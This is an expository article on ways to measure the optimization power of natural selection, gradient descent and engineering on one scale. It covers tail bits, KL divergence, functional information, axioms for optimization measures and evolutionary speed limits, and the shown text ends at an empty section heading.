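# Measuring the optimization power of evolution, gradient descent and engineering on one scale

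## Three kinds of optimizer and what a common scale must do

An optimizer, in the broad sense common in AI safety research, is any process that moves a system toward states that rank higher on some ordering, whether or not the process has a mind. Natural selection, gradient descent (the method used to train neural networks) and human engineering all fit that definition, and all three produce things that chance would almost never produce. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Only a vanishing fraction of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car at all. A rabbit's eye and the billions of numbers inside a language model are equally good examples. Several writers have tried to express the strength of such processes in one unit, so that natural selection, a training run and the work of a design office could be compared on the same scale.

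Any attempt to measure optimization on one scale starts from a target ordering, a ranking of outcomes that defines what counts as doing well. The ranking is by fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) for natural selection, by a numerical error for gradient descent, and by a specification for an engineer. Altair points out in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that nobody has to hold the ordering as a preference. A space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater ends up higher in the ordering "lower is better" without wanting anything.

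### How each one finds good designs

Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' fitness. Mutation and recombination supply the differences without regard to what would help, and differences in reproduction then change how common each variant is. By the standard equation, a variant whose carriers leave 1% more offspring than their rivals needs about 920 generations to go from 1% of a population to 99%. The organism has to live before a mutation's effect shows up in the number of its descendants, and no step involves forecasting that effect.

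Selection differs from luck because gains accumulate. Arthur illustrates this with a lock that Richard Dawkins made famous, which has 23 wheels of 26 letters each and opens on the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone trying one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes when the wheels must be solved in order, and under two minutes when all the wrong wheels spin at once. Without this retention, even a billion searchers making a billion random guesses each could expect to match a phrase of only 12 letters. The lock only illustrates how much faster a search is when it keeps improvements, since natural selection, as Arthur acknowledges, has no fixed target. If correct wheels slip too often, the search falls back to chance, and the same happens to a population whose mutation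 rate is too high for heredity to preserve gains.

Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A loss function turns the network's errors into a single number, and calculus gives the slope of that number with respect to every parameter. The algorithm moves each parameter a small distance downhill and repeats. For example, if the loss is w² for a single parameter w, then at w = 3 the loss is 9 and the slope is 6. A step of 0.1 times the slope lowers w to 2.4 and the loss to 5.76. Large networks have billions of parameters, and the software estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of data, which is why the method is called "stochastic" gradient descent. A mutation has to be tried before it is clear whether it helps, whereas a gradient gives the best direction before the step is taken, though only for the immediate neighbourhood of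 the current point.

Developers of language models use gradient descent in two main ways. In pretraining, the model processes existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is low when the actual next token had a high probability, so every token provides its own correction. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a whole attempt, such as an answer or a program, and then receives a reward. The algorithm then makes many small changes that raise the expected reward, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains for PPO, a widely used method of this type. A long attempt may receive only one number as its reward. In that respect reinforcement learning resembles natural selection, where a whole life yields one count of offspring, although the algorithm still computes a slope.

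Engineers do most of their searching on paper or in a computer. They use stress equations to rule out a weak beam before anyone buys steel, and simulations to reject a thousand wing shapes and choose a handful to prototype. Much of the theory they use comes from earlier projects. Engineers run more physical trials when each one takes little time or money. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to cut the training time of a small language model, a trial now takes less than two minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated very roughly that each further 1% of speed takes 16 hours of labour, or $2,400.

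At least two of these processes are mathematically similar. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and gradient descent as cases of one equation, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. Here θ is the traits or parameters, f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step, b is momentum and similar biases, and ξ is noise. In a population, M is the covariance of the traits, so selection cannot change a trait that does not vary. In plain gradient descent, M is a constant step size. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a closer link found by Kucharavy and colleagues, in which a class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a certain limit.

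The common equation does not supply a common unit of optimization strength. It describes the form of a step, while a unit of strength has to measure what the steps achieve or the resources they use. Frank presents the equation as a way of partitioning change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so slow and fast optimizers satisfy it equally well. It also has no obvious place for an engineer who discards a design and starts from a different principle.

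The processes are also nested. In a LessWrong question titled *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) observes that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which people apply to an architecture they choose. Steven Byrnes agreed in reply, but noted that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime much less weight. So anyone who compares evolution with gradient descent has to say whether they are comparing the learner or what it learned.

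### Bits, baselines and costs

The baseline distribution gives the probability each outcome would have if the optimizer were absent. Optimization power, in the sense of tail bits, is the number of halvings needed to get from 1 to the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the actual result. Yudkowsky proposed this measure in 2008, and each halving is one bit. Altair's example is three tosses of a fair coin, with more heads ranking higher. Three heads has a baseline probability of 1/8, so it is worth three bits. Two heads is worth one bit, because the probability of getting at least two is 1/2. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary from a research group, instead reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time.

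KL divergence compares two whole distributions instead of scoring one result. If the baseline is a fair coin and an optimizer makes it land heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Each term is the logarithm of an outcome's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probability. A coin that always lands heads would score exactly one bit. Machine learning papers often use natural logarithms, which give nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers watch KL divergence closely during training because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.

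Three more terms measure the resources an optimizer uses. An evaluation is one test of one candidate, such as one setting of the lock, one organism's life or one prototype's trial. A sample is one example used for learning, such as a photograph with the label "dog". A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication; multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion. The same event can look small or large depending on which unit is used. Running a model with 100 billion parameters once over a batch of a million tokens takes one evaluation, a million samples and about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

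Optimization power can be measured in four families of units. Bits of selection measure how improbable a result was. Search efficiency is the number of evaluations an optimizer needs to reach a fixed target, and sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. Compute equivalents measure how much computation a reference method would need to match the result.

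### What the numbers on a scale can mean

How much information a number carries depends on its scale. The standard classification comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, only puts things in order, so its numbers can be changed in any way that keeps the order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Only a ratio scale has a true zero, which "twice as much" needs to make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, whereas the Kelvin scale does support ratios.

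Most published AI scores sit low on this ladder. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims of exponential or stalled progress need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, and that no existing measure of AI capability provides one. The number of evaluations needed to reach a fixed target sits higher on the ladder. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a system for benchmarking optimization algorithms, uses this count because it is a ratio scale and so permits statements such as "seven times faster".

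Tail bits have a true zero, since the worst possible outcome scores zero, and each further bit halves the baseline probability. A 20-bit result is about a thousand times as rare as a 10-bit one, but it is not twice as good in any ordinary sense. The target ordering only ranks the outcomes, so the distances between them come entirely from the baseline.

A shared scale can work well within one family of optimizers. Machine learning engineers use "optimizer" more narrowly, for the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, and several such rules (Muon, Shampoo, SOAP) now compete. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that separate scaling laws for each rule were unstable, while one law with shared exponents and a rescaling factor per rule allowed direct comparison. But these rules all lower the same kind of loss by the same kind of step, which evolution and engineering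 do not share.

### Five tests for a unit

A ranking of optimizers is credible only if its unit remains valid when the baseline, the task or the method of counting resources changes. Its scores must also add up over successive steps and predict performance on a new task.

The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of two results. If every letter is equally likely, opening Dawkins's lock is worth 108 bits, and opening a second lock with 20 wheels, whose target is twenty Zs, is worth 94. If the baseline instead draws letters at the frequencies of ordinary English, the first falls to about 95 bits and the second rises to about 208, yet neither baseline is a mistake. Altair faces the same problem with a rocket that carries samples home, because the score depends on whether the baseline spreads the rocket over all of space or only over the orbits that its fuel allows.

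The choice of task matters because each optimizer needs the problem to have particular properties. On a smooth loss with a billion parameters, following a computed slope works far better than blind mutation. The lock has no slope to compute because a wheel halfway between two letters has no meaning, so gradient descent can't be used there.

Accounting for the resources an optimizer uses raises two difficulties, choosing a budget and deciding which resources to count. METR compared AI agents with human contributors on the speedrun by plotting improvement against dollars. Current agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so which is the stronger optimizer depends on the budget. METR put the crossing point somewhere between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. On the second difficulty, Yudkowsky concedes that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history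 of science as well as a crew of engineers. Including three centuries of physics gives a very different total from counting only the engineers' hours.

Lengths are easy to work with because they add, so two rods laid end to end are as long as their lengths combined. Tail bits also add on the lock, where each wheel contributes 4.7 bits and 23 wheels make 108. KL divergence often does not add. Bending a fair coin to 90% heads takes 0.53 bits, and bending it back takes another 0.74, so the steps total 1.27 bits even though the coin ends up fair again.

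Prediction is the hardest test for a unit, which can fail it even when the task stays the same. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) improved language models against the same reward using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence from the starting model for a comparable gain. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods, because a model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can matter a lot.

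Forecasters want to rank these optimizers because natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. If they could reliably convert its optimization power into equivalent amounts of training or research, they could estimate how much of either might produce the same result in a machine. The conversion would also inform the debate over takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

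## Scoring a result by how improbable it was

Calculating a score in tail bits requires only a list of outcomes, a ranking of them and their baseline probabilities. The formula does not depend on how a process works, so it applies equally to natural selection, gradient descent and engineering. Yudkowsky sketched it in *Optimization* (2008) and gave the main statement later that year in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

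### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation starts with the possible outcomes, ranked by the target ordering, with ties allowed, and a baseline probability for each. When the outcomes are finite in number and nothing favours any of them, counting is enough. The next step is to take the outcome that actually happened and add up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome ranked equal to it or higher. Minus the base-2 logarithm of the total is the score:

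bits(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example in which someone achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the maximum when all eight are equally likely. If the top two outcomes instead had a combined baseline probability of 1/64, the same second-best outcome would score 6 bits.

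A result reached by luck also scores bits. A random draw from eight equally likely outcomes scores 1.09 bits on average. Altair remarks in *Draft* that the middle state of any ordering already has about one bit, and he is not sure he likes this. He expects to make more use of "relative optimization", the difference between the scores of two states. By this measure, moving from the second-best state to the best scores one bit, and the reverse move scores minus one.

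Yudkowsky also wanted the score to serve as evidence of an optimizer, since chance would almost never produce a high-scoring result. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared this to a well-known misuse of p-values. A proper test compares the probability of the exact result with and without an optimizer, whereas the score also counts better results that never happened. If every optimizer of the relevant kind scores at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was at work, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound, but it affects only the inference to an optimizer, and the number of bits still measures how far up the ordering a result lies.

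### The same formula in biology

Biologists use the same formula under the name functional information. Jack Szostak introduced it in 2003 for RNA molecules, and *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues, 2007) applied it to other systems. The formula is I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ), where F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform function x at least to degree Eₓ. The target ordering ranks configurations by degree of function, and the baseline makes them all equally likely, although the formula extends to unequal probabilities.

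One of their examples is a ten-letter message that would bring the fire department to a house at the corner of Main and Maple Streets. FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN would both work. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would, which gives a working message a score of 37 bits (they print 36).

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, measured how rarely random proteins bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with 80 random amino acids in a row. Each protein stayed attached to the messenger RNA that encoded it, so they could pick out the proteins that stuck to ATP, copy their genetic instructions and repeat the process. The search yielded four new binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any known biological protein. Szostak later told ASBMB Today that such proteins were "on the order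 of one in 10¹¹ sequences", which is 36.5 bits. Simply counting the four survivors among 6 × 10¹² proteins would give about 40.4 bits. The estimated frequency is presumably higher than the raw count because each round of selection loses some of the binders.

The figure could also be too low. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP. Proteins that can bind it without the RNA may be rarer than one in 10¹¹, which would give them a higher score in bits.

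The protein and the fire message score within one bit of each other, but a child could write the message in a minute, while finding the protein took a library of trillions of molecules and many rounds of selection. Equal scores mean only that both results are equally rare in random draws from their own sets.

Hazen and colleagues note that an exact measurement requires knowing how well every possible configuration functions. Researchers usually sample instead, and a sample of n configurations can't reliably include anything rarer than one in n. That limits the measurement to about 42 bits for Keefe and Szostak's library, and to about 23 bits for the 10⁷ random programs that Hazen and colleagues tested in Avida, a simulation of artificial life. Nobody can score a rabbit's eye this way, and Yudkowsky accepts that exact figures can't be calculated for most real problems. He treats the formula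 as an ideal that practical measures approximate.

### Choosing the ordering, the baseline and the optimizer

The score of 36.5 bits for Keefe and Szostak's protein depends on using a particular ordering and baseline. Brem reports that 6.2% of the pool bound the ATP column after eight rounds of selection. The researchers then mutated the survivors and selected again, and the share rose to 34%. Each of these pools could serve as the baseline for scoring the same result.

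| What counts as success | Baseline | Score of one ATP-binding protein |
|---|---|---|
| Binds ATP | Random chains of 80 amino acids | 36.5 bits |
| Binds ATP | The pool after eight rounds | 4.0 bits |
| Binds ATP | The pool after mutation and further selection | 1.6 bits |
| Has exactly this sequence | Random chains of 80 amino acids | 346 bits |

A score measured against the random library covers the whole experiment, while one measured against a later pool leaves out the selection that produced that pool. The score also depends on how the random library was made. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* describes a search for working versions of the SH3 domain, a small protein module that binds other proteins, in two libraries built from different sets of amino acids. Working versions became more common within three rounds in one library but had not after five in the other,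 so the same function would probably score more bits against the second library.

The last row of the table shows the risk of choosing an ordering after seeing the result. Every sequence is the best possible one if the ordering is "most like this sequence". In Yudkowsky's example, someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string. A mind that wanted exactly that string would be credited with 30 bits of optimization, so an observer needs some reason to rule it out. His safeguard is to count a supposed goal as worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the events by more than the length of its own description. Here the goal takes 30 bits to state and saves 30 bits, so there is no gain. A goal such as "as many heads as possible" takes few bits to state, and it saves many if the coin keeps landing heads over thousands of flips.

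Natural selection sometimes gives no consistent ordering of outcomes. Yudkowsky mentions in *Optimization* that one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. No ranking by success fits such a cycle, so there is no set of equally good or better outcomes whose probabilities can be added up. He concludes that the process is not optimizing while the cycle continues.

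The third choice is what to count as the optimizer. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky observes that its programmers wrote it once, whereas the machine had to find good moves in every game. Suppose a win counts as 20 bits. If Deep Blue is the optimizer, a hundred independent wins count as 2,000 bits. If the programmers are the optimizer, the result to score is one program, and the hundredth win adds little beyond better evidence of how good that program is. The same problem arises whenever one optimizer builds another, as natural selection built the brains of engineers.

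The score also depends on whether tools count as part of the optimizer. A commenter on *Optimization* wrote that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could make little more than a litter. If the person alone is the optimizer, the junkyard belongs in the baseline, and a motor vehicle is much more likely there than on the island. If the optimizer is the person plus the workshop, the score is higher, but some of the credit belongs to whoever made the tools.

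### Removing the optimizer from the picture

Even with a settled boundary, we have to estimate what would have happened without the optimizer. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, finds this step artificial and illustrates why with an example from Yudkowsky. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To score the friend's driving, we have to assume a baseline driver who turns at random. If there were ten junctions with three ways to go at each, and only one correct route, arriving would score 15.8 bits.

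But Yudkowsky knows that his friend is a competent driver. If one sampled journeys from his actual beliefs, the turns would vary, but the car would reach the airport nearly every time. Against that baseline, rather than random driving, arrival scores almost zero bits. To get the 15.8 bits, he has to forget the driver's competence and keep everything else he knows about roads and cars. Demski suspects that a written procedure for this selective forgetting would need an "agency detector" at some point. One could then use the measure to check a guess about where an optimizer is, but not to find one in the first place.

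Garrett Baker raised a different objection in the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The more people know about how an agent works, the less its success surprises them, so measuring optimization by surprise seems to make the agent less of an optimizer as they learn about it. Altair replied that the relevant surprise is that of someone who assumes no optimizer is present, so learning how the agent works doesn't change the score. When Baker objected that this was an odd way to define a thing, Altair answered that optimization is defined as the movement of a system up an ordering, and that bits measure how much of it there is, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

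Another reply in the thread described a robot that tidies a room. Its owner is almost certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy, giving a tidy room a baseline probability of 1/2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits. If the owner had put that probability at 1/4, the same robot would score 2 bits. In this example, greater certainty about what would happen without the robot raises the score, which is the opposite of Baker's worry. For anyone who objects to relying on an imagined world, the reply suggested making the same mess twice, putting the robot in the room only once, and comparing the results.

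Altair's answer shows that two people who share a baseline will give the same score, even if one knows far more about the optimizer. But it doesn't give them a reason to choose the same baseline, and a third participant in the thread thought that finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem". To say how much less likely a taco is in a desert than in Berkeley, you already need to know how hard it is to get one in each place, which is close to what the measure was meant to show.

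*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a more explicit way to set the baseline by putting a reference agent in the optimizer's place. The probabilities come from the outcomes this agent produces, and it might do nothing. This works well for robots or programs that share an environment, but it is much harder to apply to evolution because nobody can rerun the history of life with another process in place of natural selection.

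### When better results earn fewer bits

A score in bits reflects how many outcomes a result beats, but not by how much. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong (2012) complained that the formula measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He argued that an AI would be no cause for fear if its solution were ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter defended the formula with an example in which half of all solutions already have a 99% chance of success. One bit then reaches that level, and another hundred bits can add at most one percentage point. This explains how a solution can be much harder to find but only slightly better, but it also means that a bit doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of improvement.

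In a few cases researchers know how much each extra bit improves performance. Hazen and colleagues cite experiments on RNA molecules that bind GTP, a relative of ATP, in which a tenfold gain in binding strength took about 10 extra bits. They also found that the gain per bit can be uneven. In Avida, the number of times a random program performed a given operation rose smoothly with functional information for a while and then jumped. They suggest that each smooth stretch belongs to a different type of solution with its own maximum.

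A ranking alone has a second problem when outcomes are uncertain. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page from Dovetail, explains that an ordering can show whether a system is moving up but not whether it is doing so more strongly than another system. Suppose one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise, while another usually reaches the second-best and occasionally the fourth-best. The ranking does not show which agent is stronger. Comparing them requires probabilities, as in the tail-bit formula, or a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability.

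MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to combine bits with utilities. They first replaced the share of baseline probability at or above a result with the share of baseline utility, counted from the worst outcome. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best supplies 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that has a utility of −1,000 but cannot happen nearly doubles that score, to 1.58 bits, because the best outcome supplies almost exactly a third of the total when utility is counted from the new low point.

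They also examined John Wentworth's result that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the length of a certain description of the world, because description length is measured in bits. An action's extra bits exactly equal its extra units of expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits. Since a utility function has no natural unit or zero, a score that depends on the choice of unit means little.

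In August 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what a good measure should do. It compares the distribution of outcomes after an action with a default distribution, and it meets six formal conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. So does adding the same number to every utility.
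4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If an action is a random mixture of two others, its score is the same mixture of their scores.

They added an informal seventh, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should not merely restate expected utility.

They proved that the only measure meeting all six conditions is the gain in expected utility divided by some chosen unit, such as the gap between two particular outcomes. The sixth condition makes an action's score an average of scores for single outcomes, and the fifth requires those averages to rank every gamble as expected utility does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two scales which agree on every gamble can differ only in their unit and their zero, as Celsius and Fahrenheit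 do. The fourth condition sets the zero at the default. The unit could still depend on the default in a subtle way that makes the measure more interesting, so they present the result as moderately strong evidence, not a complete refutation.

Tail bits meet the second, third and sixth conditions and fail the rest. The failure of the fifth is the most serious, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel demonstrate it with a uniform baseline over three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action always brings the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. The baseline probability of doing at least that well is 2/3, so the action scores 0.58 bits. A second action brings either the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. Its expected utility is 2, which is below the baseline's 2.33. The worst outcome scores 0 bits and the best scores 1.58, so the second action averages 0.79 bits, more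 than the first, even though it does worse than the baseline.

Altair would not regard this as a defect, because he holds that optimization involves only an ordering of outcomes and that utilities belong to the separate study of agents, which have to choose between gambles. This defence is reasonable for a single finished result but weaker for a process scored over many runs, because averaging the bits already treats them as amounts of something.

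Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that keeps the first five conditions. It uses KL divergence to measure how much an action disturbs the default distribution, but counts only the smallest disturbance that would have produced the same expected utility. In the example with three outcomes, the smallest change that raises expected utility to 3 moves the probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The safe action's score is the divergence between these two distributions, 0.14 bits. When an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to return to the default level. The gamble scores about −0.02 bits, so the measure correctly ranks it below the safe action.

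Garrabrant's measure does not meet the sixth condition, that the score of an uncertain process is the average of the scores of its outcomes. An action certain to bring the best outcome has an infinite score, because no finite disturbance turns a probability of 1/3 into certainty. Averaging the separate scores of the gamble's two outcomes therefore gives infinity instead of −0.02. An analyst has to know the whole distribution of results to calculate a score, but there is only one run of the evolution of life on Earth.

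None of these proposals makes different targets comparable. A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one. A universal score would have to rate them equally, because they are the same agent, or rate the first higher, because it succeeds. Someone replied that the first would probably score higher and that comparisons between different utility functions can be unfair. Natural selection, gradient descent and engineering have different targets, so comparing them raises the same problem.

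### What the search cost

The formula also leaves out how much work a result took. Opening Dawkins's lock scores 108 bits whether the search takes 10²⁵ years or two minutes. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if one ignores evaluations, time and resources, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and so always finds the best one.

In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that the formula already accounts for resource use indirectly, since an AI that spends a year on an unfinished search and is then smashed achieves nothing and scores zero. A critic replied that exhaustive search would then score differently after ten minutes than after ten years, so the measure is not well defined until someone sets a limit. By the end, they nearly agreed that a score can belong to a particular system, with its code,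 hardware and power supply, but not to an algorithm in the abstract.

The score also doesn't show how hard a result was to find. Another commenter there compared subtraction with SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. One can set up both problems so that a random guess has the same chance of being right, and the answers then earn the same number of bits. But subtraction is easy, while most computer scientists believe that no method solves SAT quickly in every case. Similarly, the top of a single smooth hill can be exactly as rare as the highest point among many hills, but an optimizer that only climbs will reliably find the first and usually miss the second. When a reader raised this problem, Yudkowsky agreed, replying that difficulty depends on the searcher and that the space around a problem looks different to a human than to natural selection.

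In *Optimization*, he had already proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he defines intelligence as efficient optimization. By his measure, evolution is stupid by human standards, even though people can't yet build a butterfly, because engineers use vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. Dividing by resources does deal with exhaustive search. On the lock, keeping the correct wheels yields about one bit per try, while blind trial yields roughly 3 × 10⁻³¹ bits.

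With the quotient, a method's efficiency depends on how improbable its target is, because bits are logarithmic and resources are not. Blind guessing takes about two tries to hit a one-in-two target, or half a bit per try. For a one-in-a-million target, it needs about a million tries for 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per try. Two optimizers can therefore be compared fairly only at the same target. The quotient also worsens the problem with SAT, since a program that solved it would use more steps than subtraction for the same number of bits and would score as less intelligent.

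A contribution to *Economic definition of intelligence* (2008) argued that something is a resource only if using it means giving up some other use. Dividing a score by the resources used would then make sense for intermediate goals but not for an ultimate one, because there is nothing further to save the resources for. An engineer who wastes steel has less for the next bridge, but natural selection has no next project that would benefit if it used fewer deaths or years on this one. Its low score per organism therefore reflects losses that matter to people.

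## Scoring natural selection in bits per generation

The simplest way to score natural selection is to count how many individuals leave no descendants. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) does this for a species in which two parents have 16 offspring. For the population to stay the same size, only two of the 16 can replace their parents. Cutting 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection supplies at most 3 bits per generation, and less in practice because many deaths have nothing to do with genes. Yudkowsky estimated roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals. That is the total for the whole gene pool, not for each animal, so all the variants under selection have to share it.

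Yudkowsky then estimated how much meaningful DNA this much selection could maintain. In mammals, copying errors affect about one base in 10⁸ per generation. Each harmful mutation eventually causes about one death, however mild it is, because a mutation that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to more carriers before it kills any. He reasoned that with 1 bit of selection per generation, a species can maintain only about 10⁸ bases. At two bits per base, that is 25 megabytes, compared with about 775 for the whole human genome.

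His own simulation contradicted the result, and he added a note saying so. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, that would allow roughly 10¹⁶ bases, about three million times as many as the human genome has.

According to a LessWrong summary of the discussion, the mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation, when it can remove many. Suppose that animals carry 10,000 harmful mutations each on average, and that random mating shuffles them thoroughly. The number per animal then has a standard deviation of about 100, the square root of 10,000. If the half with the most mutations die, the survivors carry about 80 fewer than the original average. Selection can therefore offset about 80 new mutations per animal in each generation,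 while Yudkowsky's calculation allowed about one. Selection in the wild is never this precise, so 10¹⁶ bases is not a realistic estimate either. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still thought that a gain of around 1 bit per generation fitted the history of life, since species don't appear to gain thousands of bits per generation.

### Sixty years of speed limits

The idea of a limit goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. His *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) gives the rate at which selection accumulates genetic information as H = Lₑ/ln 2 bits per generation, where Lₑ is the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better variant replaces an older one. The load is on a logarithmic scale, so if selection removes half of each generation, Lₑ is ln 2, or about 0.69, and H is 1 bit. His *Natural selection as the process of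 accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) defines genetic information by essentially the tail-bit formula.

Kimura estimated the load at 0.199, as if selection removed 18% of each generation. This load yields 0.29 bits per generation. His estimate assumed that evolution keeps the total load as low as possible and that a species replaces one gene every 300 generations. He estimated a total on the order of 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

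Robert Worden's 1995 paper, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, derives a similar limit for a different quantity. Worden (2022) explains in a postscript to the paper that this quantity is the genetic information visible in a species' bodies and behaviour. If half the members of one species have blue eyes and half brown, while every member of another has blue eyes, the second species has one more bit. Halving the spread of body weight also adds a bit. With N offspring per couple, this quantity can't grow in the long run by more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which gives Yudkowsky's 3 bits when N is 16. The limit covers the whole organism, so any one part, such as the brain, typically gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation.

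In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model that gives a very different answer. In the model, each genome is a row of G switches, and fitness is the number of switches in the good position. The population doubles by breeding, and then the less fit half dies. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. If parents also mix their genomes, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

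If G = 10,000 and the switches are set at random, the average genome has 5,000 good switches, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the worse half raises the average by about 40. Without recombination, every child is a copy of one parent apart from a few mutations, so good switches from different families can't be combined. The descendants of the best genome soon take over, and once the differences among individuals disappear, selection can't raise the average further until new mutations arise.

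Two parents who each have 5,040 good switches usually have them in different places, so with recombination some of their children inherit more than 5,040 and others fewer. This restores most of the spread, and the next cull again raises the average by about 30. At this pace nearly all the switches would be good within a few hundred generations, compared with 5,000 generations at one switch per generation.

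Worden replies to this model in his postscript. He estimates that it would let humans gain up to 10⁴ bits per generation, which he regards as absurd. He also objects that MacKay never properly defined the information being counted, and that fitness is not a sum of separate contributions from each switch. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme does, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

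The second complaint is partly right. MacKay's result still holds if fitness effects multiply rather than add. If each good switch multiplies fitness by 1.01, the genomes rank in the same order as before, and the cull depends only on the ranking. The result fails when variants are useful only in particular combinations, because recombination then breaks up good combinations as well as creating them. Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability, which treats evolution as a form of learning, also concerns how well selection copes with such interactions.

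Worden also works through a trait that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%, such as an organ for sensing electric fields. No animal would have all 40 bits by luck, so he splits the trait into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2%. One animal in 16 has the first stage by chance, and that stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which works out to 0.03 bits per generation. But he runs the stages one after another, whereas recombination saves time by letting many variants spread at once. His arithmetic applies to traits whose parts are useless until the earlier parts are in place, and is of little use for traits such as height, which depend on thousands of small and largely separate effects.

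The dispute affects estimates of how much information evolution put into brains. Worden allows the brain a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, which limits its design to about 10 million bits. He also concludes that the human brain shares about 99% of its design with those of other primates. If MacKay's rate applied to brains, neither conclusion would follow.

### Comparing evolution with and without selection

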